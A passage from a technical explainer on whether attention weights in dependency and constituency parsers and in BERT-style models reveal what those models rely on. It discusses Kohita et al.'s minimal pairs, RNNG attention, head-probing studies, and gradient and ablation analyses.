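| UDPipe | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Without attention | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| With attention | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

The parser with attention got all 14 modifier sentences right, so its score of 12 on the oblique ones cannot have come from always choosing SHIFT. Kohita and colleagues could not have ruled out that explanation by testing only the oblique sentences. The errors that appeared with predicted tags arose because UDPipe sometimes tagged the verb as a noun.

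It is less certain which difference between the sentences the parser used. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) strictly defines a minimal pair as one grammatical sentence and one with exactly one error. Kohita and colleagues' pairs instead contrast two structures, and the sentences differ in more than the key word. The balcony sentence has an extra word, the article "a", which the parser could have used to tell the two apart. "John on horseback introduces advisors" would have been a closer match for "John on Monday introduces advisors".

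The 14 oblique sentences are also less varied than the number suggests. Every one begins with "John on" and a day of the week, and each day appears twice. A parser that had learned never to attach a weekday to the noun before it would pass them all. Kohita and colleagues have a subtler idea in mind, that "Monday" is unlikely to modify a person. To separate the two, they could have added sentences such as "Lunch on Monday pleases advisors", where "Monday" does belong to the noun. (Their first pair has a different problem, since "John on Monday agrees friends" is not English.)

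Later work on language models has used similar controls. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for attention heads that link an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, as "gaseous" does in "gaseous atmosphere". To check that a head was not just attending to the previous word, the study put "kind of" between the two words in 310 sentences. In another 360 sentences, it changed the part of speech of the word that settles the meaning.

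Kohita and colleagues print the attention weights for one pair at the step where the parser must choose. They report that in the oblique sentence the parser attends more to "Monday" and "introduces", and conclude that the mechanism works as they expected. This is better evidence than a single heat map because they named the key words in advance and the comparison sentence shows the weights without the cue, but it covers only one of the 14 pairs.

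### An omitted "that"

The second set has 24 pairs built around verbs such as "found". In "John found it ignored before", "it" is the object of "found". "John found it ignored comments" omits "that" after "found", and "it" is the subject of "ignored". Psycholinguists have long used this ambiguity to study how people read, and *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tests language models on it with the same verb: "The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm".

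The parser must make its decision while "it" is on top of the stack and "ignored" is first in the buffer. The word that determines the correct choice, "before" or "comments", is second in the buffer, where the parser can already read it.

With gold tags, every system got at least 23 of 24 right on both kinds of sentence. We can infer little about attention from this result, because the gold tags contain the answer. They mark "it" as accusative in the first sentence and nominative in the second, and "ignored" as a participle in one and a past-tense verb in the other.

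With predicted tags, the parsers failed on almost all the sentences with the unspoken "that". UDPipe's parser got none of the 24 right, and the other two got one each. Kohita and colleagues traced the failures to the tagger, which marked "it" as accusative and then often mistook the next word for a participle or an adjective. To parse such a sentence correctly, the parser would have had to disregard two wrong tags, with only one noun as evidence against them.

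They still see a sign of progress. In seven of the 24 sentences, the parser with attention recognized that a clause followed the first verb, although it made the last noun the head of that clause. The parser without attention did this in two. Kohita and colleagues compare the weights for a sentence where the parser found the clause with those for one where it didn't. The last noun had slightly more weight in the first, and they suggest that this may have led the parser to the clause. This comparison is weak because a noun's score in this parser depends only on the noun and its position. If the two sentences ended in different nouns, that alone could explain the difference in weight.

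### A ceiling on every weight

The formula for the weights prevents any position from having more than about 2.72 times the weight of another, a limit that Kohita and colleagues do not discuss. Attention scores usually go straight into the softmax, but here each score passes through the sigmoid first and comes out between 0 and 1. Its exponential therefore lies between 1 and e, which is about 2.72.

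The largest possible weight arises when one position has a score close to 1 and the other 17 have scores close to 0:

$$a_{max} = \frac{e}{e + 17} \approx 0.14$$

If all the scores were equal, each position would have a weight of 1/18, or about 0.056. Even if training had led the parser to put as much weight as possible on "Monday", the word would get at most 0.14. The parser therefore could not match the 0.9996 that Ma and colleagues' parser gave to "ended".

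*Sessa* (2026) proves in general that scores differing by at most Δ give weights differing by a factor of at most e<sup>Δ</sup>. In ordinary attention, Δ can be much larger than 1. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each attention head of the language model Gemma 2B as it read a long file of code. The average gap was 5.69, which allows one weight to be nearly 300 times another.

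Empty slots also take a large share of the total. When the parser has to decide about "Monday", only seven of the 18 positions are filled: the artificial root of the tree, "John", "Monday", "on", "introduces", "advisors" and the full stop. The other eleven hold NULL, and under the formula they must together receive at least 37% of the word weights. Even if the parser skipped empty slots, no weight could exceed 0.31 in this configuration.

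Because the weights are so close together, differences in the length of c<sub>i</sub> can matter more than differences in weight. If the vector for "on" were three times as long as the vector for "Monday", "on" would contribute more to the sum even if "Monday" had the largest possible weight and "on" the smallest. A heat map that runs from white for the smallest weight to black for the largest would hide how narrow the range is.

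The formula also limits how the weights can respond to context. Here q is fixed after training, and a word in a given position always gets the same score. The other words in the configuration affect its weight only through the total in the denominator. Liu and Zhang's parser instead scores each word against the decoder state, so the same word can score high at one step and low at the next.

"Introduces" is first in the buffer in both sentences of the pair, so it has the same score in both. Sixteen of the 18 positions hold the same words. The other two are the top of the stack, which holds "Monday" in the oblique sentence and "balcony" in the other, and one slot for a dependent, which is empty in the oblique sentence and holds "a" in the other. If "Monday" scored at least as high as "balcony", only the empty slot can make the oblique sentence's total smaller, and by no more than e − 1, or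 1.72. The total is never below 18, so the word weight on "introduces" can be at most about 10% higher in the oblique sentence. The same limit applies to its tag weight when the tags are correct. "Introduces" gains no weight relative to "John" or "advisors", because the ratios between unchanged positions stay the same.

The parser learned which words to weight more heavily in which positions. It is therefore hard to accept Kohita and colleagues' description of it as learning where to focus in each context. Such weighting may be useful, and "Monday" may well be a word the parser learned to weight more heavily on top of the stack, but a rise in the weight on "introduces" is a by-product of how the weights are calculated.

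### Exchanging the weights within a pair

The rise from 0 to 12 correct sentences shows that adding attention changed what the parser does, but not that the weights at the decisive step produced SHIFT. Kohita and colleagues compared two separately trained networks, and training with attention can also change the embeddings and the matrix W. The network with attention might recognize "John on Monday" mainly by its vectors and only slightly by the weights.

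A direct test would keep the sentence and change only the weights. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, did this with GPT-2, a language model, to study gender bias. One of their prompts is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", paired with a version ending in "he". They ran the model on the first prompt but gave its attention heads the weights from the second, then measured how much the probabilities of two continuations changed. They call this the indirect effect, the part of the pronoun's effect that passes through attention. To measure the direct effect, they changed the pronoun but kept the original weights. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) uses closely related steps, called replay and freezing, to test whether changes in attention carry the effect of a persuasive prompt.

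An experimenter would stop the parser at "John on Monday", record the probabilities of SHIFT and RIGHT-ARC, and then replace the attention weights for words, tags and labels with those from "John on a balcony". If RIGHT-ARC became more probable than SHIFT, the decision depended on the weights. The reverse swap would show whether the weights from the Monday sentence can make the parser choose SHIFT for "balcony". The weights are easy to swap because both sentences have the same 18 fixed slots, despite their different lengths.

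The experimenter should compare probabilities at that step as well as finished trees. Kohita and colleagues' parser uses beam search, which keeps the five best action sequences and chooses the one with the best overall score. SHIFT could be the second most probable action at "Monday" and still be in the chosen sequence. A heat map of that step would then not show which step determined the parser's choice.

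The experiment also needs a control, because any unfamiliar weights might disturb the parser. Hanna and Mueller (2024) included one in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, which studied ambiguous sentences, some with an omitted "that". They found internal features of a small language model that respond to subjects and others that respond to objects. Switching the subject features off and the object features on made the model prefer the object reading, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The parser experiment could use a similar control, with weights from an unrelated sentence, although Hanna and Mueller changed features rather than attention weights.

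Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, studied attention in parsers with paired sentences, including "The professor noticed (that) the grant gained more attention". Shifts in attention correlated with changes in the arcs, at between 0.86 and 0.99 for their main parser. But a close match is to be expected, because these are graph-based parsers, in which the attention scores directly determine the arcs. The paper did not test the effect of altering the scores, and it left transition-based parsers to future work.

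In Kohita and colleagues' parser, the exchange might well leave most decisions unchanged. It could reduce the contribution of "Monday" by a factor of 2.72 at most, and it would change the contribution of any word the two sentences share by less than 20%. The vector for "Monday" would still be in the sum, and its spelling would still reach the network unweighted. Such a limited change would be likely to reverse the choice only where SHIFT had a narrow lead over RIGHT-ARC.

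## Comparing attention with what linguists annotate

Kohita and colleagues' test pairs cover a few dozen hand-written cases. With a treebank, a researcher can make a much larger comparison by counting how often the largest attention weight falls on the word linguists would call the syntactic head. Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, did this for a parser that builds trees of phrases.

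### A parser that turns each finished phrase into one vector

Their parser is a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG). It opens phrases with NT and closes them with REDUCE, much like Liu and Zhang's phrase-building parser, but it is a generative model, which means that it gives a probability to the words as well as to the tree. Where Liu and Zhang's parser shifts the next word onto the stack, an RNNG has to predict that word, with an action called GEN. Its "buffer" holds the words generated so far, the opposite of the term's usual meaning. The probability of a sentence x with a tree y is the product of the probabilities of the actions that produce them:

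$$p(x, y) = \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

To parse a sentence, a second version of the RNNG that does not generate words proposes 100 trees, and the generative version scores them.

In an RNNG, unlike in Liu and Zhang's parser, REDUCE combines the parts of a phrase into a single vector, a step called composition. Suppose the RNNG has just generated "tomatoes" in the running example. The top three items on its stack are an open noun phrase, "red", and "tomatoes". REDUCE replaces all three with one vector for the whole noun phrase. The original RNNG computes this vector with a bidirectional LSTM.

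The full RNNG chooses each action from summaries of the stack, the buffer and the past actions. These are redundant, since the buffer and the past actions together determine what is on the stack, but only the stack contains composed vectors. Kuncoro and colleagues therefore trained versions that lacked one or two of the three:

| Version | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full RNNG | 93.3 | 105.2 |
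| Without past actions | 93.2 | 105.7 |
| Without buffer | 93.3 | 106.1 |
| Without stack | 92.5 | 113.1 |
| Stack only | 93.6 | 101.2 |
| Stack only, with attention | 93.5 | 100.9 |

Perplexity is effectively the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. An ordinary LSTM language model, which does not model trees, had a perplexity of 113.4, so modelling the tree without the stack barely improved word prediction. Kuncoro and colleagues conclude that the RNNG works because of composition. The F1 scores differ by only about a point, but all versions scored trees that another parser had proposed, which may have narrowed the differences. The scores come from separately trained versions, so, as with Liu and Zhang's comparison of averaged and learned weights, they do not show how much the full RNNG relied on each part.

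### Gated attention over the children of a phrase

An LSTM's composed vector is hard to interpret, so Kuncoro and colleagues replaced the composition step of the stack-only parser with one that uses attention. When REDUCE closes a phrase whose children have the vectors c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and so on, the network first computes a weight for each child:

$$a = \mathrm{softmax}\left([c_1\; c_2\; \cdots]^{\top} V\, [u; o_{nt}]\right)$$

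Here u summarizes the parser's state, o<sub>nt</sub> is a vector for the phrase's label, such as NP, and V is a matrix that training sets. The weights produce a sum, m = Σ a<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>. A gate then decides how much of this sum to keep:

$$g = \sigma\left(W_1 t_{nt} + W_2 m + b\right)$$

$$c = g \odot t_{nt} + (1 - g) \odot m$$

The vector t<sub>nt</sub> is a second vector for the label, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate g has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each entry. If that value is 0.8, the phrase's vector takes 80% of that entry from the label and 20% from the children.

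Liu and Zhang's parser computes its attention weights before it chooses an action, while the RNNG computes them after it has chosen REDUCE. So the weights on "red" and "tomatoes" cannot have influenced the decision to close the noun phrase. They can affect only later decisions, through the vector that stays on the stack.

### Prepositions, nouns and a missing verb

Kuncoro and colleagues measured how concentrated the weights were in unseen test sentences. They again used perplexity, which here gives the effective number of children that share the weight. The average was well below 2 for every type of phrase, and much lower than equal weights would have given. The comparison with equal weights is the better evidence of concentration, because the perplexity of a phrase with two children cannot exceed 2.

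They print weights for 30 phrases, including these:

| Phrase | Weights, in order |
|---|---|
| the final hour | 0.00, 0.18, 0.81 |
| of + noun phrase | 0.97, 0.03 |
| at + noun phrase | 0.99, 0.01 |
| handle + noun phrase | 0.09, 0.91 |
| to + verb phrase | 0.99, 0.01 |
| did + n't + verb phrase | 0.39, 0.60, 0.01 |
| Canadian Auto Workers union president | 0.09, 0.31, 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 |

The last phrase has a perplexity of about 4.7 out of a possible 5, so the weights there are nearly equal. Kuncoro and colleagues included it among the noun phrases with the most divided attention. In simple noun phrases, most of the weight goes to the last noun, some goes to adjectives and almost none goes to "the" or "their". In nearly all prepositional phrases, the preposition gets most of the weight. When "and" joins two noun phrases, it gets almost all the weight, but when it joins single nouns, the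 weight may go to the first noun or the last. Linguists have defended each of these analyses of "and".

The parser's attention weights match the heads that most linguists would choose for noun phrases and many would choose for prepositional phrases, but they don't match for verb phrases. When "handle" is followed by a noun phrase, the verb gets a weight of 0.09 and the noun phrase 0.91, although every established set of rules makes the verb the syntactic head.

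### Turning the weights into dependency trees

To measure overall agreement, Kuncoro and colleagues converted the phrase trees of the standard English test set into dependency trees. In each phrase, they treated the child with the largest attention weight as the one containing the syntactic head and attached the other children to it. They then compared the resulting arcs with those that two sets of hand-written rules derive from the same trees. Agreement was 49.8 UAS with the rules Michael Collins used in a 1997 parser and 40.4 UAS with the rules for Stanford Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme.

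One disagreement about a head can make several arcs wrong, so getting only half the arcs right is weaker evidence than it may seem against the claim that the parser discovered syntactic heads. Suppose that in "Tom likes red tomatoes." the weights pick "tomatoes" as the head of the noun phrase, the noun phrase as the head of the verb phrase, and the verb phrase as the head of the sentence. Only the second choice departs from the usual rules, but it makes "tomatoes" the root of the sentence, with both "likes" and "Tom" attached to it. The evaluation ignores the full stop, which leaves four arcs. Only the arc from "tomatoes" to "red" is right, so the UAS is 25%.

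The errors fit this pattern. Measured against Collins's rules, the attention trees gave the wrong syntactic head to about 90% of verbs, 50% of nouns, 30% of determiners and 6% of particles. The score of 49.8 is well above the 27% of arcs that picking a child at random in every phrase would get right, on average, in the running example. Kuncoro and colleagues report no such baseline for the test set, which makes their two scores harder to judge.

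The gap between the two scores comes from the annotation. Stanford's scheme favors content words as heads, so it attaches "to" and auxiliaries such as "did" to the main verb, while Collins's rules let "to" head its phrase. The same weight of 0.99 on "to" is correct under Collins's rules and wrong under Stanford's. Kuncoro and colleagues give a similar explanation, that Stanford's rules take more account of meaning while the RNNG is a purely syntactic model.

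### Why neither a match nor a mismatch settles what the parser used

Attention weights that match linguists' rules are plausible, but not necessarily faithful to what the parser uses. For example, after "likes red tomatoes", the parser might generate a full stop whatever the noun phrase contains, even though the weight is on "tomatoes".

The design gives the RNNG's weights one advantage over those of Liu and Zhang's parser, where information about a word can bypass attention through the decoder state. The RNNG with attention has only a stack, and REDUCE removes the children from it, so later actions can use information from "red" or "tomatoes" only through the phrase's vector. The weights suggest that a preposition shapes its phrase's vector, and a separate experiment seems to support this. Kuncoro and colleagues trained a version without phrase labels and plotted its vectors for 40 randomly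 chosen prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses. Phrases that began with the same kind of connecting word, such as "for" or "at", lay close together whether linguists labelled them as prepositional phrases or as clauses.

The low weight on "handle" is harder to interpret. Kuncoro and colleagues suggest that the parser may have found a different grammar, in which nouns are at the centre of verb phrases, but they leave the idea to later work. They point out that training rewarded the parser for making the sentences and trees probable, not separately for parsing accurately. But the weight may not reflect how the parser used the verb. Before REDUCE combines "handle" and its noun phrase into a verb phrase, "handle" is a separate element on the stack while the parser opens the noun phrase and predicts its words. The parser may rely heavily on the verb at that stage, when the verb does what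 linguists expect of a syntactic head, and then keep little of it because the rest of the sentence seldom needs it. The weight of 0.09 describes only what the parser keeps. Even that may be enough, since a later layer could still recover the verb's contribution if it lies in a direction that the noun phrase's vector does not use.

The gate also affects how much each attention weight contributes to the result. In an entry where the gate is 0.8, the weight of 0.91 on the noun phrase amounts to 0.18 of the result, and the 0.09 on "handle" to less than 0.02. A heat map of the weights would look the same whether the gate were 0.1 or 0.9. Kuncoro and colleagues give no typical gate values. They found that training without labels lowered F1 only from 94.2 to 93.5 when they ignored labels in scoring, but this was again a comparison of separately trained networks.

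The noun phrase that gets 0.91 is also a composed vector, which mixes its own children with the label NP. The large weight could be passing on information about the particular noun, or only the fact that the verb now has an object. Kuncoro and colleagues infer that the verb phrase looks most similar to the noun under it, but the weight is evidence only that the verb phrase resembles the noun phrase's vector. They also do not state whether the bidirectional LSTM still processes the children before attention combines them. If it does, the noun phrase's vector carries information about "handle" too.

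An experimenter could test the two explanations of the low weight by replacing the vector for "handle" with another verb's during composition and checking how the later probabilities change. Other researchers have intervened in a similar way by disabling attention in trained parsers.

### Attention heads that match single relations

Many parsers now build on pretrained language models such as BERT, which are trained to predict words in large amounts of text. Designers of some parsers train an attention head to point to each word's syntactic head, so we should expect it to match the annotation. A match in BERT is more surprising because its training includes no annotated trees. The evidence in the rest of this section comes from such language models, not from parsers.

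Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of the 144 attention heads in a BERT model as a tiny parser. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's guess. The best single head reached 34.5 UAS, against 26.3 for always choosing the next word. Heads did much better on particular relations. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the exercise with a larger BERT and with RoBERTa, a model of the same design with longer training on more data. They ignored the direction of the arcs. Both groups compared the heads with a fixed guess, such as "the word to the right", chosen to suit each relation. The table gives the percentage of arcs that the best head recovered:

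| Relation | BERT (Clark) | Fixed guess (Clark) | BERT, larger (Htut) | RoBERTa (Htut) | Fixed guess (Htut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 |

The scores for objects and determiners are far above the fixed guess. Picking the best of many heads doesn't explain them either, since the best heads of an untrained BERT recovered fewer than 17% of the arcs in each of these four relations. For adjectives, though, a head that always attended to the next word would do nearly as well. So in the running example, a dark cell linking "red" to "tomatoes" might reflect only position.

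The results for whole trees were much worse. Htut and colleagues built the highest-scoring tree from each head's weights and gave the procedure the correct root, but the trees were not substantially better than those made by attaching each word to its neighbour. RoBERTa's heads also matched the annotation less well than BERT's on all four relations, although RoBERTa is the stronger model on a wide range of language tasks. This suggests that a close match may not be a good measure of what a model can do with syntax.

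Clark and colleagues found a case where the largest weights had little effect. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to a marker that separates two texts. They used gradients to show that, from layer 5 onwards, changing the weights on this marker barely changed the model's output. They suspect that a head attends to the marker when its usual function doesn't apply. They ignore the marker when they use a head's weights to predict syntactic links, so a head can count as linking an object to its verb even if it gives the verb only a small part of its weight.

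They also trained a small parser on the weights of all 144 heads together with ordinary word vectors. It reached 77 UAS, compared with 58 for a network that had only the word vectors and the distances between words. The weights therefore contain a good deal of syntax, but this doesn't show that BERT uses it. Clark and colleagues say they wanted to find out what BERT had learned rather than to explain its predictions.

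### Changing the heads instead of only observing them

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later intervened on such heads during training, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). As BERT trained, its attention suddenly came to match syntactic relations, and soon afterwards its accuracy on the BLiMP minimal pairs rose. When they trained BERT with a penalty on large weights between syntactically related words, that rise did not occur. This is strong evidence that the attention matters for learning grammar. But the penalty applied to every head, so it may have lowered accuracy by making it harder for related words to exchange information at all. Rewarding the same weights helped early in training and hurt later, and across ordinary training runs, a closer match between attention and syntax was not associated with better abilities.

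Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, switched off attention heads one at a time in trained models and measured how well the models predicted human reading times. Switching off heads that matched syntactic relations sometimes affected these predictions more than switching off other heads, and sometimes didn't. However, predicting reading times is quite different from grammatical ability.

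The most direct test is Timkey and Linzen's *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (October 2026), which examined four heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had picked out because they attend from verbs to subjects. In "The woman by the window is", "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. At the verb, Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to put their whole weight on "window". They then scored the model's preference between the two adjectives on a scale from 0, as if the sentence were "The window is", to 1, as if it were "The woman is".

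Over 46 sentences, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. Doing the same to random sets of four other heads had a larger effect on the two adjectives in 12% of simulations, so the syntactic heads did not meet the preset 5% threshold for being called special. They narrowly met it on a second measure, which covered all possible next words, where the figure was 3.5%.

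The effect may be small partly because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. The vector at "window" can already carry information about "woman", so heads forced to attend to "window" may still receive some of it. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network hold the same information, or that the heads mattered only early in training. Redundancy would make any test of a few heads hard to interpret. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect even though the job is essential.

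*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a similar result for a translation model. It examines heads that attend strongly to words needed to choose, for example, the right gender. Setting the attention weight on those words to values from 0.01 to 0.99 in two of these heads indicated that neither head was crucial to the choice.

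Other researchers started by measuring how heads affect the model's output, and found some that matter a great deal. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how the language model Pythia-1b chooses "is" or "are" after "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Replacing the output of one attention head with its average removed 67% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing it with the same head's output from the other sentence moved the preference 68% of the way to the wrong verb. Early in training, two other heads were mostly responsible for the choice, and this head took over while accuracy stayed high. This gives some support to the idea that heads can remain after they stop being useful.

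Their result doesn't contradict Timkey and Linzen's. A verb's number is simpler information than the identity of its subject, and the two models differ. Yao and colleagues also replaced the head's output, which includes the content of the vectors, and left its attention weights alone. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) also changed outputs rather than weights. It strengthened the output of several heads in a Pythia model, which improved accuracy on BLiMP, including on agreement across intervening phrases. Attention may also contribute less than other components. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) switched off components one by one as models changed the structure of sentences, and found that the layers that process each word separately accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%.

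Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, identified the heads that matter before looking at their weights. They gave models prompts in 29 languages, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", and swapped each head's output between prompts with different pronouns. In languages where verbs change with the subject, the 20 heads with the largest effects put on average only about 0.29 of their weight on the pronoun, which determined the verb's form, and about 0.69 on words other than the pronoun and the verb to be conjugated. These are averages, so some of the 20 heads may attend mainly to the pronoun, but a search for heads whose largest weight falls on the subject could miss many that agreement depends on.

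## Measuring what trained parsers rely on

Gidi and colleagues measured how much each attention head affected a model's output before they looked at its attention weights. Researchers have studied parsers in a similar way, by calculating how sensitive a parser's scores are to each word, removing words from its input, and switching off parts of its attention. The transition-based parser in these experiments has no attention, and the parser with attention has no stack or buffer, so the experiments don't directly test a heat map like Liu and Zhang's. But the results show that the words a parser relies on can differ greatly from the positions it reads.

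### How sensitive a score is to each word

Falenska and Kuhn (2019), in *The (Non-)Utility of Structural Features in BiLSTM-based Dependency Parsers*, studied a parser closely similar to Kiperwasser and Goldberg's. A bidirectional LSTM encodes the sentence, and a small network then scores each possible action from only three contextual vectors, those of the top two words on the stack and the first word in the buffer. Just before step 7 of the running example, these are "tomatoes", "likes" and the full stop. The parser has already attached "red" to "tomatoes" and removed "red" from the stack, so the network does not receive the vector for "red".

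Older parsers also received features for the children of stack words, meaning the words already attached to them. Falenska and Kuhn wanted to know why newer parsers do well without these features. They trained a version with eight additional vectors, most of them for children, and its LAS averaged 75.56 over ten treebanks, compared with 76.43 for the version with three vectors. When they removed the LSTM, adding the leftmost child of the top stack word raised LAS by 5.15 points, and adding the rightmost child of the second stack word raised it by another 1.12. This suggests that the LSTM had already put information about the children into the three vectors.

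To find out where the information came from, they used gradient impact, the kind of measure that Brunner and colleagues applied to BERT. The impact of word i on a vector or score v is

$$\mathrm{impact}(v, i) = 100 \times \frac{\left\lVert \partial v / \partial x_i \right\rVert}{\sum_j \left\lVert \partial v / \partial x_j \right\rVert}$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the input vector of word i, before the encoder mixes in any context. The derivative gives the change in v for a tiny change in x<sub>i</sub>, and the double bars denote the derivative's length. If the lengths for the five tokens of the running example were 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8, their total would be 4, and "red" would have an impact of 0.8/4, or 20%.

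Falenska and Kuhn first measured the impact of words on each other's contextual vectors. A word five positions away had an average impact below 2.5%, but around 5% if it was the syntactic head or the head of the head. Words 15 or more positions away still had some effect. The encoder had therefore learned to mix in words according to their grammatical relations as well as their distance.

They then measured each word's impact on the score of the action the parser chose. The three words whose vectors the parser reads had the most impact. The rightmost child of the second stack word and the leftmost child of the top stack word came next. These same two positions had helped the parser without an LSTM. Both had more impact than the second buffer word, although the second buffer word is present in far more configurations.

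Some of this effect may come from distance rather than grammar. If no arcs cross, every word that lies between the top two stack words in the sentence descends from one of them, so the children at these two positions tend to be close to both. For example, "red" is between "likes" and "tomatoes". Falenska and Kuhn compared words at equal distances when they studied contextual vectors, but not when they studied the scores of this parser's actions.

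*What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?* (Gaddy, Stern and Klein, 2018) analyzes a parser that builds trees of phrases. This parser also has a bidirectional LSTM and no attention, but it scores every possible phrase instead of choosing actions. Nearby words had the largest gradients, though words 40 positions away still had substantial ones. Many sentences are shorter than that, so in principle almost any word could influence a decision about any phrase.

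### Where gradients mislead

A gradient measures the response to a tiny change, which can be close to zero even for a word that the decision depends on. Suppose the score for RIGHT-ARC(dobj) were

$$\tanh(4r) + 0.1\,l$$

where r is the evidence from "red", l is the evidence from "likes", and each is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is erased. The function tanh levels off near 1, so at r = 1 its slope is only about 0.005, while the slope for "likes" is 0.1. Gradient impact would credit "likes" with about 95% of the influence and "red" with 5%. But erasing "red" would lower the score by 1.0, and erasing "likes" would lower it by only 0.1. Researchers call such a gradient saturated. Falenska and Kuhn's scoring network uses tanh as well, so their averages may understate the influence of words for which the parser already has ample evidence.

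A high impact can also mislead, because the parser chooses an action by comparing scores. If "red" raised the scores of LEFT-ARC and RIGHT-ARC by the same amount, it could have a high impact on the chosen action's score without affecting the choice. Falenska and Kuhn measured impact only on the chosen action's score. The gradient of the difference between the two best scores would have come closer to showing why the parser preferred one action to the other.

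### Training a parser without certain words

Removing a whole word avoids the problem of saturation. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) proposed explaining a network's decisions by erasing input words, parts of word vectors or internal units and observing what changes. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would reverse a decision.

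Falenska and Kuhn trained a new parser for each position, with the word in that position removed. In the parser without the leftmost child of the top stack word, for example, they recalculated all the contextual vectors at every configuration as if that child were not in the sentence. Before step 7 of the running example, this parser's encoder would read "Tom likes tomatoes." When several words fitted a position, they removed one at random, so the parser never lost more than one word at a time.

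Before step 7, the parser has already attached "red", and the correct action is RIGHT-ARC(dobj) with or without it, so any loss of accuracy in this design can't come from a change in the correct answer. Deleting "red" before step 6 would change the task itself.

The largest losses in accuracy came from removing the two child positions with the highest impact. The loss depended on both a position's impact and how often a word filled it. Removing the rightmost child of the third stack word barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that recalculating the vectors at every step was not damaging in itself.

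Falenska and Kuhn caution that removing a word also changes the distances between the others. Without "red", "tomatoes" comes directly after "likes", and the encoder may have used the gap between them. Accuracy fell even when they removed one of the three main words from the encoder but still gave its vector to the scoring network. They suggest that the parser no longer had accurate information about how far apart the words were. They therefore treat the losses as approximations of each word's influence.

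A retrained parser, like Liu and Zhang's parser with averaged weights, can compensate for what it lacks, so the loss shows how hard a word is to replace, not how much the original parser relied on it. Falenska and Kuhn conclude that information about children strongly influences the parser's decisions. The ablations alone would not justify this, but the gradients came from the original parser and pointed to the same two positions. This agreement is fairly convincing because saturation could distort only the gradients, and compensation only the losses after retraining.

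Gaddy and colleagues also trained new parsers with limited context. One version let the LSTM read only a few words on each side of each edge of a phrase. With three words on each side, F1 was 89.92, compared with an average of 92.22 for the full parser. Larger windows narrowed the gap, but words more than ten positions away still made a noticeable difference.

Another version kept the distant words but shuffled them, without moving any word across the edge. This worked much better than removing them but worse than leaving them in order, even when a fairly large window around the edge stayed intact. The parser therefore benefits from knowing both which words are far away and what order they come in. Because these parsers were new, the comparison is again evidence of what information is hard to replace.

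### A weight on a position covers many words

Falenska and Kuhn's parser has no attention weights, but it would be easy to draw a heat map of the vectors it reads. Before step 7, the cells for "likes", "tomatoes" and the full stop would be dark, and those for "Tom" and "red" would be blank. The map would show exactly which vectors enter the scoring network, but it would not show that "red" matters, even though "red" is in one of the two positions with the most impact after the three that the parser reads.

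Learned attention weights have the same limitation. In the weighted sum of Liu and Zhang's parser, the effect of a small change in word j is

$$\frac{\partial h_{att}}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i \alpha_i \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j} + \sum_i h_i \frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The first term covers the word's effect on every contextual vector in the sum, and the second covers its effect on the weights. A heat map shows only α<sub>i</sub> from this formula.

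A small calculation shows how much the first term alone can change the picture. Suppose each contextual vector in the running example gets 40% of its gradient impact from its own word and 15% from each of the other four tokens. Suppose too that all the vectors are equally sensitive overall and that the effects add up without cancelling. With the made-up stack weights from before, the share of "red" would be 0.24 × 0.40 + 0.76 × 0.15 = 0.21. The same calculation for every token gives:

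| Token | Attention weight in the stack segment | Share of the influence on the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| likes | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| red | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| tomatoes | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| . | not in the segment | 0.15 |

"Tomatoes" has 21 times the weight of "Tom" but only about twice its influence. The full stop influences the sum even though it isn't in the stack segment. The other four words are in the same order in both columns only because the example gives every vector the same mixture. If the vector for "tomatoes" had taken more from "red" than from its own word, "red" could have had the most influence.

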